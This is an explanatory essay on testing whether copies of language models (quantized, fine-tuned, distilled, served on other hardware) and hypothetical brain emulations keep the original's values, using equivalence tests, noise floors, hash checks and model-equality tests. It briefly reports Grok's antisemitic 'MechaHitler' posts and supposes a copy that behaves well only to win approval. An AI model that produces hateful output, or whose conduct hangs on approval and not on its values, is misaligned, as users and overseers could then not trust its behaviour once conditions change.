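# How to verify that a copy of a mind preserves the original's values

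## Copies of minds and what it means to keep the same values

Engineers duplicate language models, compress them, train them further and use them to teach smaller models. Some neuroscientists hope eventually to rebuild a particular brain in software from a scan. Each method is meant to produce a copy that carries on from the original, and people who rely on the copy may need to know whether it still has the original's values. Anyone who has both the original and the copy of a language model can run them side by side and compare their behavior, but for people the question is still mostly hypothetical.

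Suppose a company can no longer afford to run its language model at full size, so it stores each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size and barely changes the model's benchmark score. The company still has to determine whether the smaller model would make the same hard choices as the original.

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested a similar case using a reward model, which scores answers so that other systems can select the better one or learn from it. The original picked the right answer in 88.41% of 2,985 pairs, and its 4-bit copy did so in 88.38%. The copy chose differently on 119 pairs, but 60 of the changes were for the worse and 59 for the better, so the average barely moved. The changes were concentrated in pairs where the original had only a slight preference, which is where one would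 look for hard choices. Shewale and colleagues warn that a changed choice is not the same as damage. It is not the same as a changed value either, since many of the pairs test whether the model can identify the correct answer, which is largely a matter of skill.

### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input until someone trains the model again. To process a text, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through the model's layers in order. The numbers the layers compute are called activations, and they differ from input to input.

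This calculation produces the next-token distribution, which gives every possible next token a probability. The software then draws one token from the distribution (a step called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw can vary. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at zero it always does. Above zero, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

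Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th of *N* tokens, having seen the ones before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, equivalent to guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a change in the one token that matters. Suppose a single token in a text of 1,000 determines whether a request is granted. The original gives "refuse" a probability of 0.51 and "grant" 0.49. A copy that swapped those two probabilities and changed nothing else would prefer "grant", but its perplexity would rise only from 8 to about 8.0003. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted such reversals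 directly across 802 compressed and perturbed copies of 19 models.

### Ways of copying, from most to least exact

An exact copy of a model's files preserves every weight, but conduct depends on more than the weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and not the underlying model, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. An update that restored old instructions was active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. If xAI's account is right, comparing the weights before and after would have shown no difference.

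The same files can also behave slightly differently on other hardware or software. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, put the same 2,400 questions to two models that choose from fixed lists of options. With one serving program, a restart reproduced every output exactly. With another, a restart changed as many as 22 answers, or 0.92%. Moving the uncompressed models to a different program changed between 6 and 16 answers. The weights were the same in every case, so any test of a copy has to allow for this variation.

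Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, which rounds them but keeps the model's structure. One 4-bit format shrank the larger of Blagojevich and Sunderland's models from 54 gigabytes to under 17. Across both models and two such formats, 3.5% to 5.8% of answers changed, well above the drift. Most of their questions have little to do with values. Social-bias tests are closer to values, and on these *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) records changes in 13% to 14% of responses on two datasets and 21% on a third, even where the overall bias score did not shift significantly. Pruning deletes weights or entire layers and leaves the rest at full precision. Whatever the deleted parts computed is lost unless the remaining parts can compensate. Less is known about how pruning affects choices. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model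 can shrink, notes that the earlier work it reviews on changed answers had not measured layer deletion in a model of its type.

Fine-tuning adjusts the original's weights by training them on new examples. It usually preserves most of the original's knowledge but may change its priorities, sometimes deliberately. *Geometry of Values* (2026) uses dilemmas in which two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) conflict, so a ranking of the three settles every case. Even small models learned to apply a chosen ranking stably after a light form of fine-tuning. Later training could presumably install a different ranking.

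In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher), so no weights need to be copied. The student may be smaller or have a different design. It learns what the teacher's answers revealed on the chosen prompts. If none of those prompts made a particular priority relevant, the student has no obvious way to acquire it. The teacher's internal organisation may not carry over either.

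A model of a person built from records has a similar problem, with worse data. The builder collects messages, interviews or diaries, and either trains a language model on them or places them in its prompt. The model reflects only what the person happened to put into words. Diaries are a poor guide to what their writers would do under a threat they never faced, and if the person has died, nobody can ask them.

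Brain emulation fits awkwardly at the bottom of this scale, because it aims to carry over far more than any set of records could. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines an emulation as a computational model that aims to match a brain's components and its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. The choice of level may leave out something important. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of a brain's network in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tags on its proteins, among other things. A builder who omits one of these is assuming that the person's character does not depend on it. No one can yet test that assumption on a human being, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades off.

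### What counts as a value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as desirable goals that hold across particular situations, serve as standards for judging actions and are ranked by importance. Nearly everyone favours both honesty and kindness, but people rank them differently, so one person tells a dying friend the truth and another does not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, adapt the idea to language models and define a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure behind its subjective judgments in many contexts. Under both definitions, the values to check in a copy are roughly the stable priorities that guide a mind's choices across situations.

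Several other things also affect choices, and a difference in any of them can look like a difference in values. Capability is the most troublesome. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another, and reports that larger models come steadily closer to human preferences. The larger models may have different priorities, or they may just be better at keeping track of who is on the crossing. A compressed copy that loses track of a pedestrian will choose differently from its original even if it ranks lives in the same way. Missing knowledge can have the same effect, as when a copy recommends a drug because it no longer knows that the drug is addictive. Style can mislead even when the choice is the same. A curt refusal and a warm one express the same priority, but a casual reader might think the curt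 copy cares less.

Momentary mood is harder to separate from values, because a language model's counterpart to mood is the other text in its prompt. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) adds emotionally charged but irrelevant text to moral scenarios. Negative text made one small model less likely to choose actions associated with pleasure and loyalty, even where the right choice was fairly clear. Other models showed no consistent pattern. If unrelated emotional text can shift a model's choice, a single answer is weak evidence of its priorities.

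Zhang and colleagues make instability of this kind central to their account. They asked two well-known models to predict the emoji in a tweet, five times per tweet at a low temperature, and got inconsistent answers for over half of the tweets. They argue that the answers nonetheless vary around a stable centre. The emoji test is weak evidence for that, since guessing an emoji hardly involves anyone's priorities. Their survey is better evidence. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on Schwartz's ten value dimensions. About half of the 21 models they describe in detail varied less than the people of any country in their human data. They attribute a model's expressed values jointly to its weights, its prompt and its reasoning before it answers, which fits the Grok episode well. Anyone comparing two models' weights should therefore hold the prompt and the reasoning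 fixed.

### Dispositions or inner causes

Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a desire, and the disagreement carries over to values. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the main positions. For a dispositionalist such as Robert Stalnaker, a desire is a tendency to do whatever would bring about the desired thing if one's beliefs were true. Daniel Dennett's view is close to this: a system has desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On either account, a value is a pattern in what a mind would choose, whatever mechanism produces it. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require inner states that are about something and that cause the behaviour. On this view, a mind that values honesty contains a state that represents honesty and inclines it to choose honestly. Some researchers already look for such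 states in language models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), for example, sorts individual neurons by whether they take part when a model expresses a value unprompted, when a prompt asks for the value, or in both cases.

The readings can give different answers about the same copy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town whose residents are programs built around a language model. One resident started with a written description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The software fed that goal into the resident's planning, and the resident invited all the others and asked what activities they would like. Suppose a copy lacks the written goal. Its builders have instead trained it on the original's history until it has thousands of separate habits, each tying one kind of encounter to one kind of remark, and together these habits reproduce the original's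 choice in every possible situation. On the dispositional reading, the copy wants the party as much as the original did, but on Fodor's reading it doesn't, because it has no internal state about a party to cause the invitations.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company aims to give its Claude models, asks Claude to avoid clearly wrong acts because of its own good values, and not just because Anthropic approves. A copy motivated only by approval would match an original with such values on every test where the approved act is also the ethical one. But the copy fails on the dispositional reading too, since it would behave differently if the approval changed. Those tests miss the difference because they never separate the two motives. It is more contentious whether two minds could have different values even if their results matched on every possible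 test.

### Two questions that are easily confused with this one

Keeping the same values does not make a copy the same individual. Two perfect copies of one model can both keep its values, though they can hardly both be the one original, and a person who loses her faith at forty is still the same person with different values. Philosophers disagree about what the individual is in the case of a language model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, not to the model or the hardware. On that view, each new conversation has a new interlocutor, presumably with the same values as the last. According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, Jonathan Birch rejects this view, which he links to Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological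 continuity, meaning overlapping links of memory, intention and character. Values would be part of that continuity, so evidence that a copy kept them is relevant to whether it preserves what matters in survival, but does not settle the question.

Checking that a copy preserves the original's values also doesn't show whether those values were good. A faithful copy of a cruel mind is also cruel, and a kinder copy fails the test even if the change is an improvement. This matters in practice because most ready-made tests of a model's ethics compare it with an ideal or with average human opinion. An original and its copy can be equally far from either standard in different directions, so similar scores don't show that they share the same values. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that training might leave a model with subtly or egregiously bad values, and an exact copy of that model would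 have the same bad values.

### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

Original and copy are behaviourally equivalent if they respond alike, within a stated tolerance, over a stated range of situations. They have to be compared case by case, because totals can hide changes in individual answers. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one of Blagojevich and Sunderland's 4-bit copies differed from its original by a net six correct answers, but about 1,000 answers had changed. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, points out that two trained models can agree on every input anyone has tried and still disagree on the next one, so tests can refute equivalence but cannot establish it beyond the cases they cover. He concludes that anyone who calls two models the same should state the range of inputs and the tolerance.

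Mechanistic comparison checks whether the internal parts and processes that produce the behaviour correspond in the original and the copy. Matching weights one by one is often the wrong way to do this. As Glukhov explains, shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, gives a network whose weights are arranged differently but which computes exactly the same function. An investigator therefore has to decide in advance which internal differences to ignore. This is fairly easy for a quantized copy, since each of its parts comes from a known part of the original. A distilled student may have no parts that correspond to its teacher's, in which case the investigator has to look for states that play the same role in producing a choice.

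## Stating the claim and the difference that will be tolerated

"The copy keeps the original's values" is too vague to test. A tester has to turn it into a claim that some possible result would refute, and write that claim down before seeing any results. Suppose people ask a language model whether to keep a friend's secret or to tell someone whom the secret could harm, and the model's owner wants to switch to a 4-bit copy. A testable claim might read:

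> When users bring dilemmas about friends' secrets, the copy advises telling at a rate within 2 percentage points of the original's March release. The rates are measured on a random sample of these dilemmas, with the current system prompt and at temperature zero.

The claim specifies a conflict of values (loyalty against preventing harm), a range of situations, a tolerance, and the original's version and system prompt. It includes the system prompt because of cases like Grok's, and the version because a company that hosts a model may update it without telling anyone. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to use a provider's programming interface rather than its website, because the interface lets them select an exact version.

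Published claims rarely set a tolerance in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 statements that a compressed model was as good as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None did so. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number taken from the test results.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

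An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two models did not differ. Suppose the original advises telling in 10 of 100 dilemmas and the copy does so in 15 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.29), even though the copy advised telling 50% more often. With so few dilemmas, the test was unlikely to detect anything but a very large change.

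*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that there is one and the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. Many published comparisons of compressed models leave both possibilities open. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on a single benchmark task. In 69% of those involving older models, and 78% of those involving newer ones, the data neither showed a difference in accuracy nor ruled out a 2-point difference.

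### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the copy passes only if the data refute that. The standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST), works like this:

1. Fix the tolerance *m*, here 2 percentage points.
2. Put *n* dilemmas to each model. Calculate *d*, the copy's rate minus the original's, and its standard error SE, which measures how far *d* would typically stray by chance.
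3. Test whether the copy's rate could be lower by *m* or more. The data rule this out if (*d* + *m*)/SE is at least 1.645.
4. Test whether it could be higher by *m* or more. The data rule this out if (*d* − *m*)/SE is at most −1.645.
5. Declare the rates equivalent only if both tests succeed.

With a threshold of 1.645, a copy whose true difference is outside the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of passing. An equivalent rule is to pass the copy if, and only if, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −*m* and +*m*.

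Suppose the original and the copy each answer 4,000 separate dilemmas, and the original advises telling in 10.0% and the copy in 10.6%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.68 points, so the interval runs from −0.5 to +1.7 and the copy passes. With the same rates but only 1,000 dilemmas each, the interval runs from −1.6 to +2.8 and the copy fails, although the difference would again not be significant in an ordinary test.

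Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that using both kinds of test gives four possible outcomes. The rates can be equivalent with no detectable difference, different and not equivalent, undetermined (as in the smaller test above), or both different and equivalent. The last outcome happens when a very large test detects a real difference smaller than the tolerance.

The number of dilemmas needed depends on the original's rate, the tolerance and two error rates. If both models really advise telling 10% of the time, Lakens's formula gives

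*n* = [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9] × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02² ≈ 3,850

for each model, or about 3,900 with a little to spare. The bracket is the variance of the two models' answers. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a wrong pass, and 1.282 from the wish to give a perfectly faithful copy an 80% chance of passing. That leaves a 20% chance of a wrong failure, which the formula splits between the two tests. Halving the tolerance to 1 point would quadruple the number, to about 15,400. A copy with a small but acceptable difference needs more dilemmas than a perfect one, and the number grows without limit as the true difference approaches the tolerance.

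The dilemmas have to be independent. Ten rewordings of one story about a cheating husband are closer to one item than to ten. Putting the same 390 dilemmas to each model ten times doesn't help either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise from a model's varying answers from the noise due to the choice of questions, and repetition reduces only the first kind.

### Putting the same dilemmas to both models

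The calculation above assumes that each model gets its own dilemmas, which is wasteful. Some dilemmas call for telling much more strongly than others, and if one model happens to get more of these, its rate goes up for reasons that have nothing to do with its values. When both models face the same dilemmas, this source of error cancels out. The only items that affect the difference are those on which the models disagree, so the formula becomes

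*n* = *p* × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.02²

where *p* is the share of dilemmas on which they disagree. At 5% disagreement the test needs about 1,070 dilemmas, against 3,850 separate ones for each model. If the two models' answers were unrelated, they would disagree on 18% of dilemmas and the formula would give 3,850 again.

Singh found that in published comparisons this design typically cut the number of items needed to about a quarter. The reduction depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the questions are, so the tester should estimate the disagreement rate in a small pilot. The test sizes in Singh's tables are somewhat too low. They are based on an 80% chance of passing each of the two tests, which gives a perfectly faithful copy only about a 60% chance of passing both. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 40% more items.

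Using the same dilemmas also lets the tester count the flips in each direction. Suppose 1,000 dilemmas produce these results:

| | Copy: keep the secret | Copy: tell | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Original: keep the secret** | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| **Original: tell** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both models advise telling in exactly 10% of cases. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the copy passes the equivalence test. But the copy's advice differs from the original's on 10% of the dilemmas, 5% in each direction, and the copy advised keeping quiet in half of the cases where the original advised telling.

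McNemar's test (1947) uses only the two cells where the models disagree. If *b* dilemmas flipped one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 50 flips each way the result is 0. With 70 and 30 it is 16, which is strong evidence that the copy leans one way. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact version that treats every flip as a coin toss and calculates how often a fair coin would give such an uneven split. They test only for a loss of accuracy. A test of values should check for shifts in both directions, since a shift towards telling and a shift towards secrecy are both departures from the original.

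McNemar's test detects whether more scores changed in one direction than the other, so it can miss a large amount of change that is balanced. In the most extreme case in Singh's collection, a small and untypical comparison, a third of the scores on one exam subject flipped, equally in both directions, and the test gave *p* = 1. Balanced flips on a smaller scale are common, and 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical total scores had some.

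Whether balanced flips matter is disputed. Kübler and colleagues argue that the number of flips is a poor sign of damage. One of their compressed models changed the score on 8.7% of questions with no detectable loss of accuracy. Their argument is persuasive for accuracy, because a user who wants correct answers loses nothing if the errors move to other questions. Balanced flips in moral choices may also be harmless if they are scattered among near-ties. They are more worrying if the copy now tells others about drugs more often and about affairs less often, because its priorities have then changed in both areas. A separate table for each kind of situation would show such changes.

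*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that an updated model scored 1.6 points higher overall on knowledge questions and gained in economics, law and psychology, but got worse at physics. Testing each area separately can reveal such losses, but it also makes a faithful copy more likely to fail at least one test. If the copy has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five, so each test needs more items.

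### The noise floor

Even a restart can change some answers, so the tester should first run the original twice on the same dilemmas and count the disagreements. This count is the noise floor, and disagreements between the copy and the original mean little unless they exceed it.

When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same command at temperature zero, 1.3% of its scores flipped. Changing the software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. A 4-bit copy flipped 12.6%, far more than the setup could explain. The rate of change between identical runs can be higher for choices between values. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) made eight models choose between pairs of values in dilemmas that the models themselves had elaborated. When the same prompts were repeated at temperature zero, between 1.4% and 8.3% of choices changed, depending on the model. Wording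 had a larger effect. Each dilemma came in five versions, and in 31% to 43% of these sets the choice was not the same in all five. The original and the copy should therefore receive identical wording.

Questionnaires can be even noisier. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that when 50 models answered the same three questionnaire items twice, only 70.5% of the pairs of answers matched exactly. A copy that matched its original on 70% of such items would agree with it about as often as the original agrees with itself.

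If another language model grades the answers, the grader adds its own noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning one such grader on the same responses moved the total by only about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts. The repeat run therefore has to include the grading, or the tester may mistake the grader's inconsistency for a change in the copy.

Above temperature zero, one answer per dilemma is a poor guide to what either model tends to do. Cacioli asked two versions of a model 2,000 exam questions ten times each and counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by more than measurement error would explain. Comparing single answers at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that had changed by this standard, and 25% of the questions it flagged had moved no more than measurement error would explain. Three answers per question would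 have given good reliability in that study, but *A validity-guided workflow* mentions 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much a model varies.

Repeated answers also prevent an error that can arise when the original's disagreement with itself is used as the noise floor. Suppose the original advises telling 60% of the time on a certain dilemma. Two of its own answers will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A copy that always advised telling would disagree with the original only 40% of the time, so by a count of disagreements it would seem closer to the original than the original is to itself, even though it has turned a slight preference into a fixed rule. Comparing the rates on each dilemma, here 60% against 100%, reveals the change.

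### Failures too rare to compare

A tolerance of 2 percentage points is useless for conduct that should almost never occur. If the original reveals a user's secret to a stranger once in 10,000 conversations and the copy does so once in 100, the difference is only about 1 percentage point, so the copy could pass the equivalence test despite revealing secrets a hundred times as often. For failures like this, the claim should instead limit either the copy's rate or the ratio of the copy's rate to the original's.

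Even a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which drug-safety researchers call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials would not appear in 3,000 trials about 74% of the time, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. In a million conversations, that fault would occur about 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester would need roughly 30,000 trials.

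*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough a study's detection methods were whenever it reports no harm. The same question applies here, because if the grader notices only half of the failures, the ceiling on the failure rate after 3,000 clean trials doubles to 0.2%. The definition of a failure matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of incidents under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest counts any answer that is harmful, should have been refused, or is incoherent.

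When testers cannot run enough trials, a forecast may help. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures risk on a continuous scale in a small test and projects how that risk will grow with the number of queries. This needs far fewer trials than waiting for a failure, but it works only if the pattern continues beyond the range of the test.

### Who sets the tolerance

Setting the tolerance requires a judgment that statistics can't supply. Tomek and colleagues say that it depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result, and that people may reasonably disagree about it if they give their reasons. If a copy handles 50,000 dilemmas about secrets a month, a 2-percentage-point tolerance allows it to advise telling in up to 1,000 more cases a month than the original would. That may be acceptable for surprise parties, but hardly for secrets that could put someone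 in danger. Values that protect people from severe or irreversible harm need a tighter tolerance, and therefore a larger test.

A known difference can also help set the tolerance. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a tolerance of 5 points to compare its best models with one another because the next group was 30 to 48 points behind. Someone testing values could likewise measure the gap between the original and a model with plainly different priorities, then allow the copy to differ from the original by only a small fraction of that gap.

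Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for choosing a tolerance use the smallest difference they have the resources to detect. This is sensible in exploratory psychology, but it is a bad rule for a copy that people will rely on, because the tester with the fewest resources would get the widest tolerance.

The choice of tolerance can decide whether a copy passes. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03. A developer who saves money if the copy passes has a motive to prefer the wider tolerance. This is a reason to fix the tolerance before the test and to give a say to the people who would be harmed if a bad copy passed. US guidance for drug makers already sets such a range. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio between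 a new version of a drug and the existing one must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

The tolerance can differ by direction. An owner might accept a copy that is somewhat more discreet than the original but not one that is less discreet. Such a rule may be good policy, but it protects discretion rather than testing whether the copy has kept the original's balance between discretion and preventing harm.

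### Grades of trust in a copy

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, make a similar distinction formally. Their copies are retrained systems, with either the training data or the learning algorithm changed. Given a case, such as a patient's details, a system assigns a probability to every possible output. The tester decides which outputs are relevant and compares the copy's probabilities with the original's. This gives four grades:

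| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Justifiably Trustworthy | Every output has the same probability in both systems |
| Equally Trustworthy | Every relevant output has the same probability in both |
| Weakly Trustworthy | Every relevant output is at least as probable in the copy, and the same outputs are possible in both |
| Almost Trustworthy | Every relevant output is at least as probable in the copy |

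One example is software that rates hepatitis as absent, minor, moderate, major or extreme. If only the last three ratings matter, an Equally Trustworthy copy assigns each of them the same probability as the original does. A Weakly Trustworthy copy may overestimate their probabilities, which doctors might accept if the software only suggests further tests. An Almost Trustworthy copy may also have lost the "minor" category.

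Only the top two grades correspond to preservation, and the second does so only for the outputs that someone has judged relevant. The lower two are one-sided, like the rule that lets a copy become more discreet, and they allow drift. Suppose an original keeps a secret with probability 0.6, and successive copies do so with probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If keeping the secret is the relevant output, each copy is Weakly Trustworthy with respect to the one before it, and the last is also Weakly Trustworthy with respect to the original. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two systems with identical behaviour can each start an endless line of Almost Trustworthy copies without the two lines ever matching again.

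The top two grades prevent such drift because they require exact equality, but no finite number of trials can establish that two probabilities are exactly equal. Testers therefore have to allow a tolerance, and a copy can then be within tolerance of its immediate predecessor but not of the original. If the original advises telling in 10% of cases, its copy in 11.9% and a copy of that copy in 13.8%, each step is within a tolerance of 2 points, but the last model is 3.8 points from the first. Every new copy has to be compared with the version of the original named in the claim, however well its immediate predecessor did.

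## Confirming that a supposedly exact copy is the same model

Someone who holds the files of both models can start by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the hashes match, the tester can assume that every weight is identical.

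A hash mismatch is less informative than a match, because saving the same weights in another format or editing a line of description in the file also changes the hash. After a mismatch, the tester can load both files and compare the weights directly. The check should also cover the smaller files that come with the weights, such as the one that defines how the software splits text into tokens. The reference hash has to come from the original's developer, since a supplier who altered the weights could publish the hash of the altered file.

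### What a match leaves open

Matching hashes show that the weights are the same on disk. Software can still round them to fewer bits while loading them, run them on different hardware or sample at a higher temperature. The system prompt, memory and tools can also differ. A copy that can read a user's past conversations could reveal more secrets than an original that can't, and a copy that can send email might reveal a secret itself instead of advising the user to reveal it.

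In spring 2026, users complained that Claude's responses had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in products built on the model, including its coding agent, Claude Code. The service that runs the model was unaffected. In early March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. Later that month, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. In April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of its replies, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Comparing hashes of the weights would presumably not have revealed any of these changes. These were losses of skill, but a model that loses its record of why it decided to keep something confidential might also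 disclose it later.

### Why identical weights can give different answers

Even with all these settings fixed and the temperature at zero, a hosted model can answer the same question differently from one request to the next. The differences begin with rounding, because the order of operations can change a rounded result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

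A model's answer to the same prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up long sums. Engineers often attribute the varying answers to parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this is not the main cause, because the operations a language model uses to answer give exactly the same result whenever the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

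The company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a small difference can grow. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. On a dilemma where the original is almost undecided, that could change the advice the model gives.

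When Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

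With this guarantee, if a tester runs both sets of files on the same machine with the same software, a difference of even one token shows that the models or their settings differ. The guarantee doesn't extend to a different chip or a new software version, where the rounding may change again, so the tester still has to measure a noise floor there.

### One model on several serving systems

Large providers often run the same model on several kinds of hardware, and a fault in one kind can change the model's behavior for only some users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three such bugs from August and early September 2025, when Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google under what it called strict equivalence standards. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude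 Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The other two were on Google's chips, where a misconfiguration corrupted the output of several models, and a fault in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, disturbed the selection of likely tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the faults from August 5 to September 4. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Anthropic* (2025). A single comparison on one afternoon could easily have missed such faults too, or caught one and led testers to blame the model. Testers should therefore sample at several times and through every route that users take.

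### Testing a model that is only available through a service

Users of a hosted model have no file to hash, and a provider could publish the correct hash while running something else. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test that needs only the model's replies. It works like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect replies to them from the original and from the service, with the same sampling settings. The original can be a published set of weights on the tester's own machine, or the same service at an earlier date.
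2. Score the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. This score, *k*, is called a string kernel.
3. Calculate the average score for pairs of replies from the original (*A*), pairs from the service (*B*), and pairs with one reply from each (*C*). The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
4. Shuffle all the replies between the two groups at random, recalculate the MMD, and repeat many times. The *p*-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

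Suppose two replies from the original match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service also match at 12, and a reply from the original matches a reply from the service at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If all the replies came from the same model, the mixed pairs would also match at about 12 positions and the MMD would be close to 0.

Gao and colleagues tried this on quantized copies and on copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the change. More than half the time, it could also detect light fine-tuning on programming code, using the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

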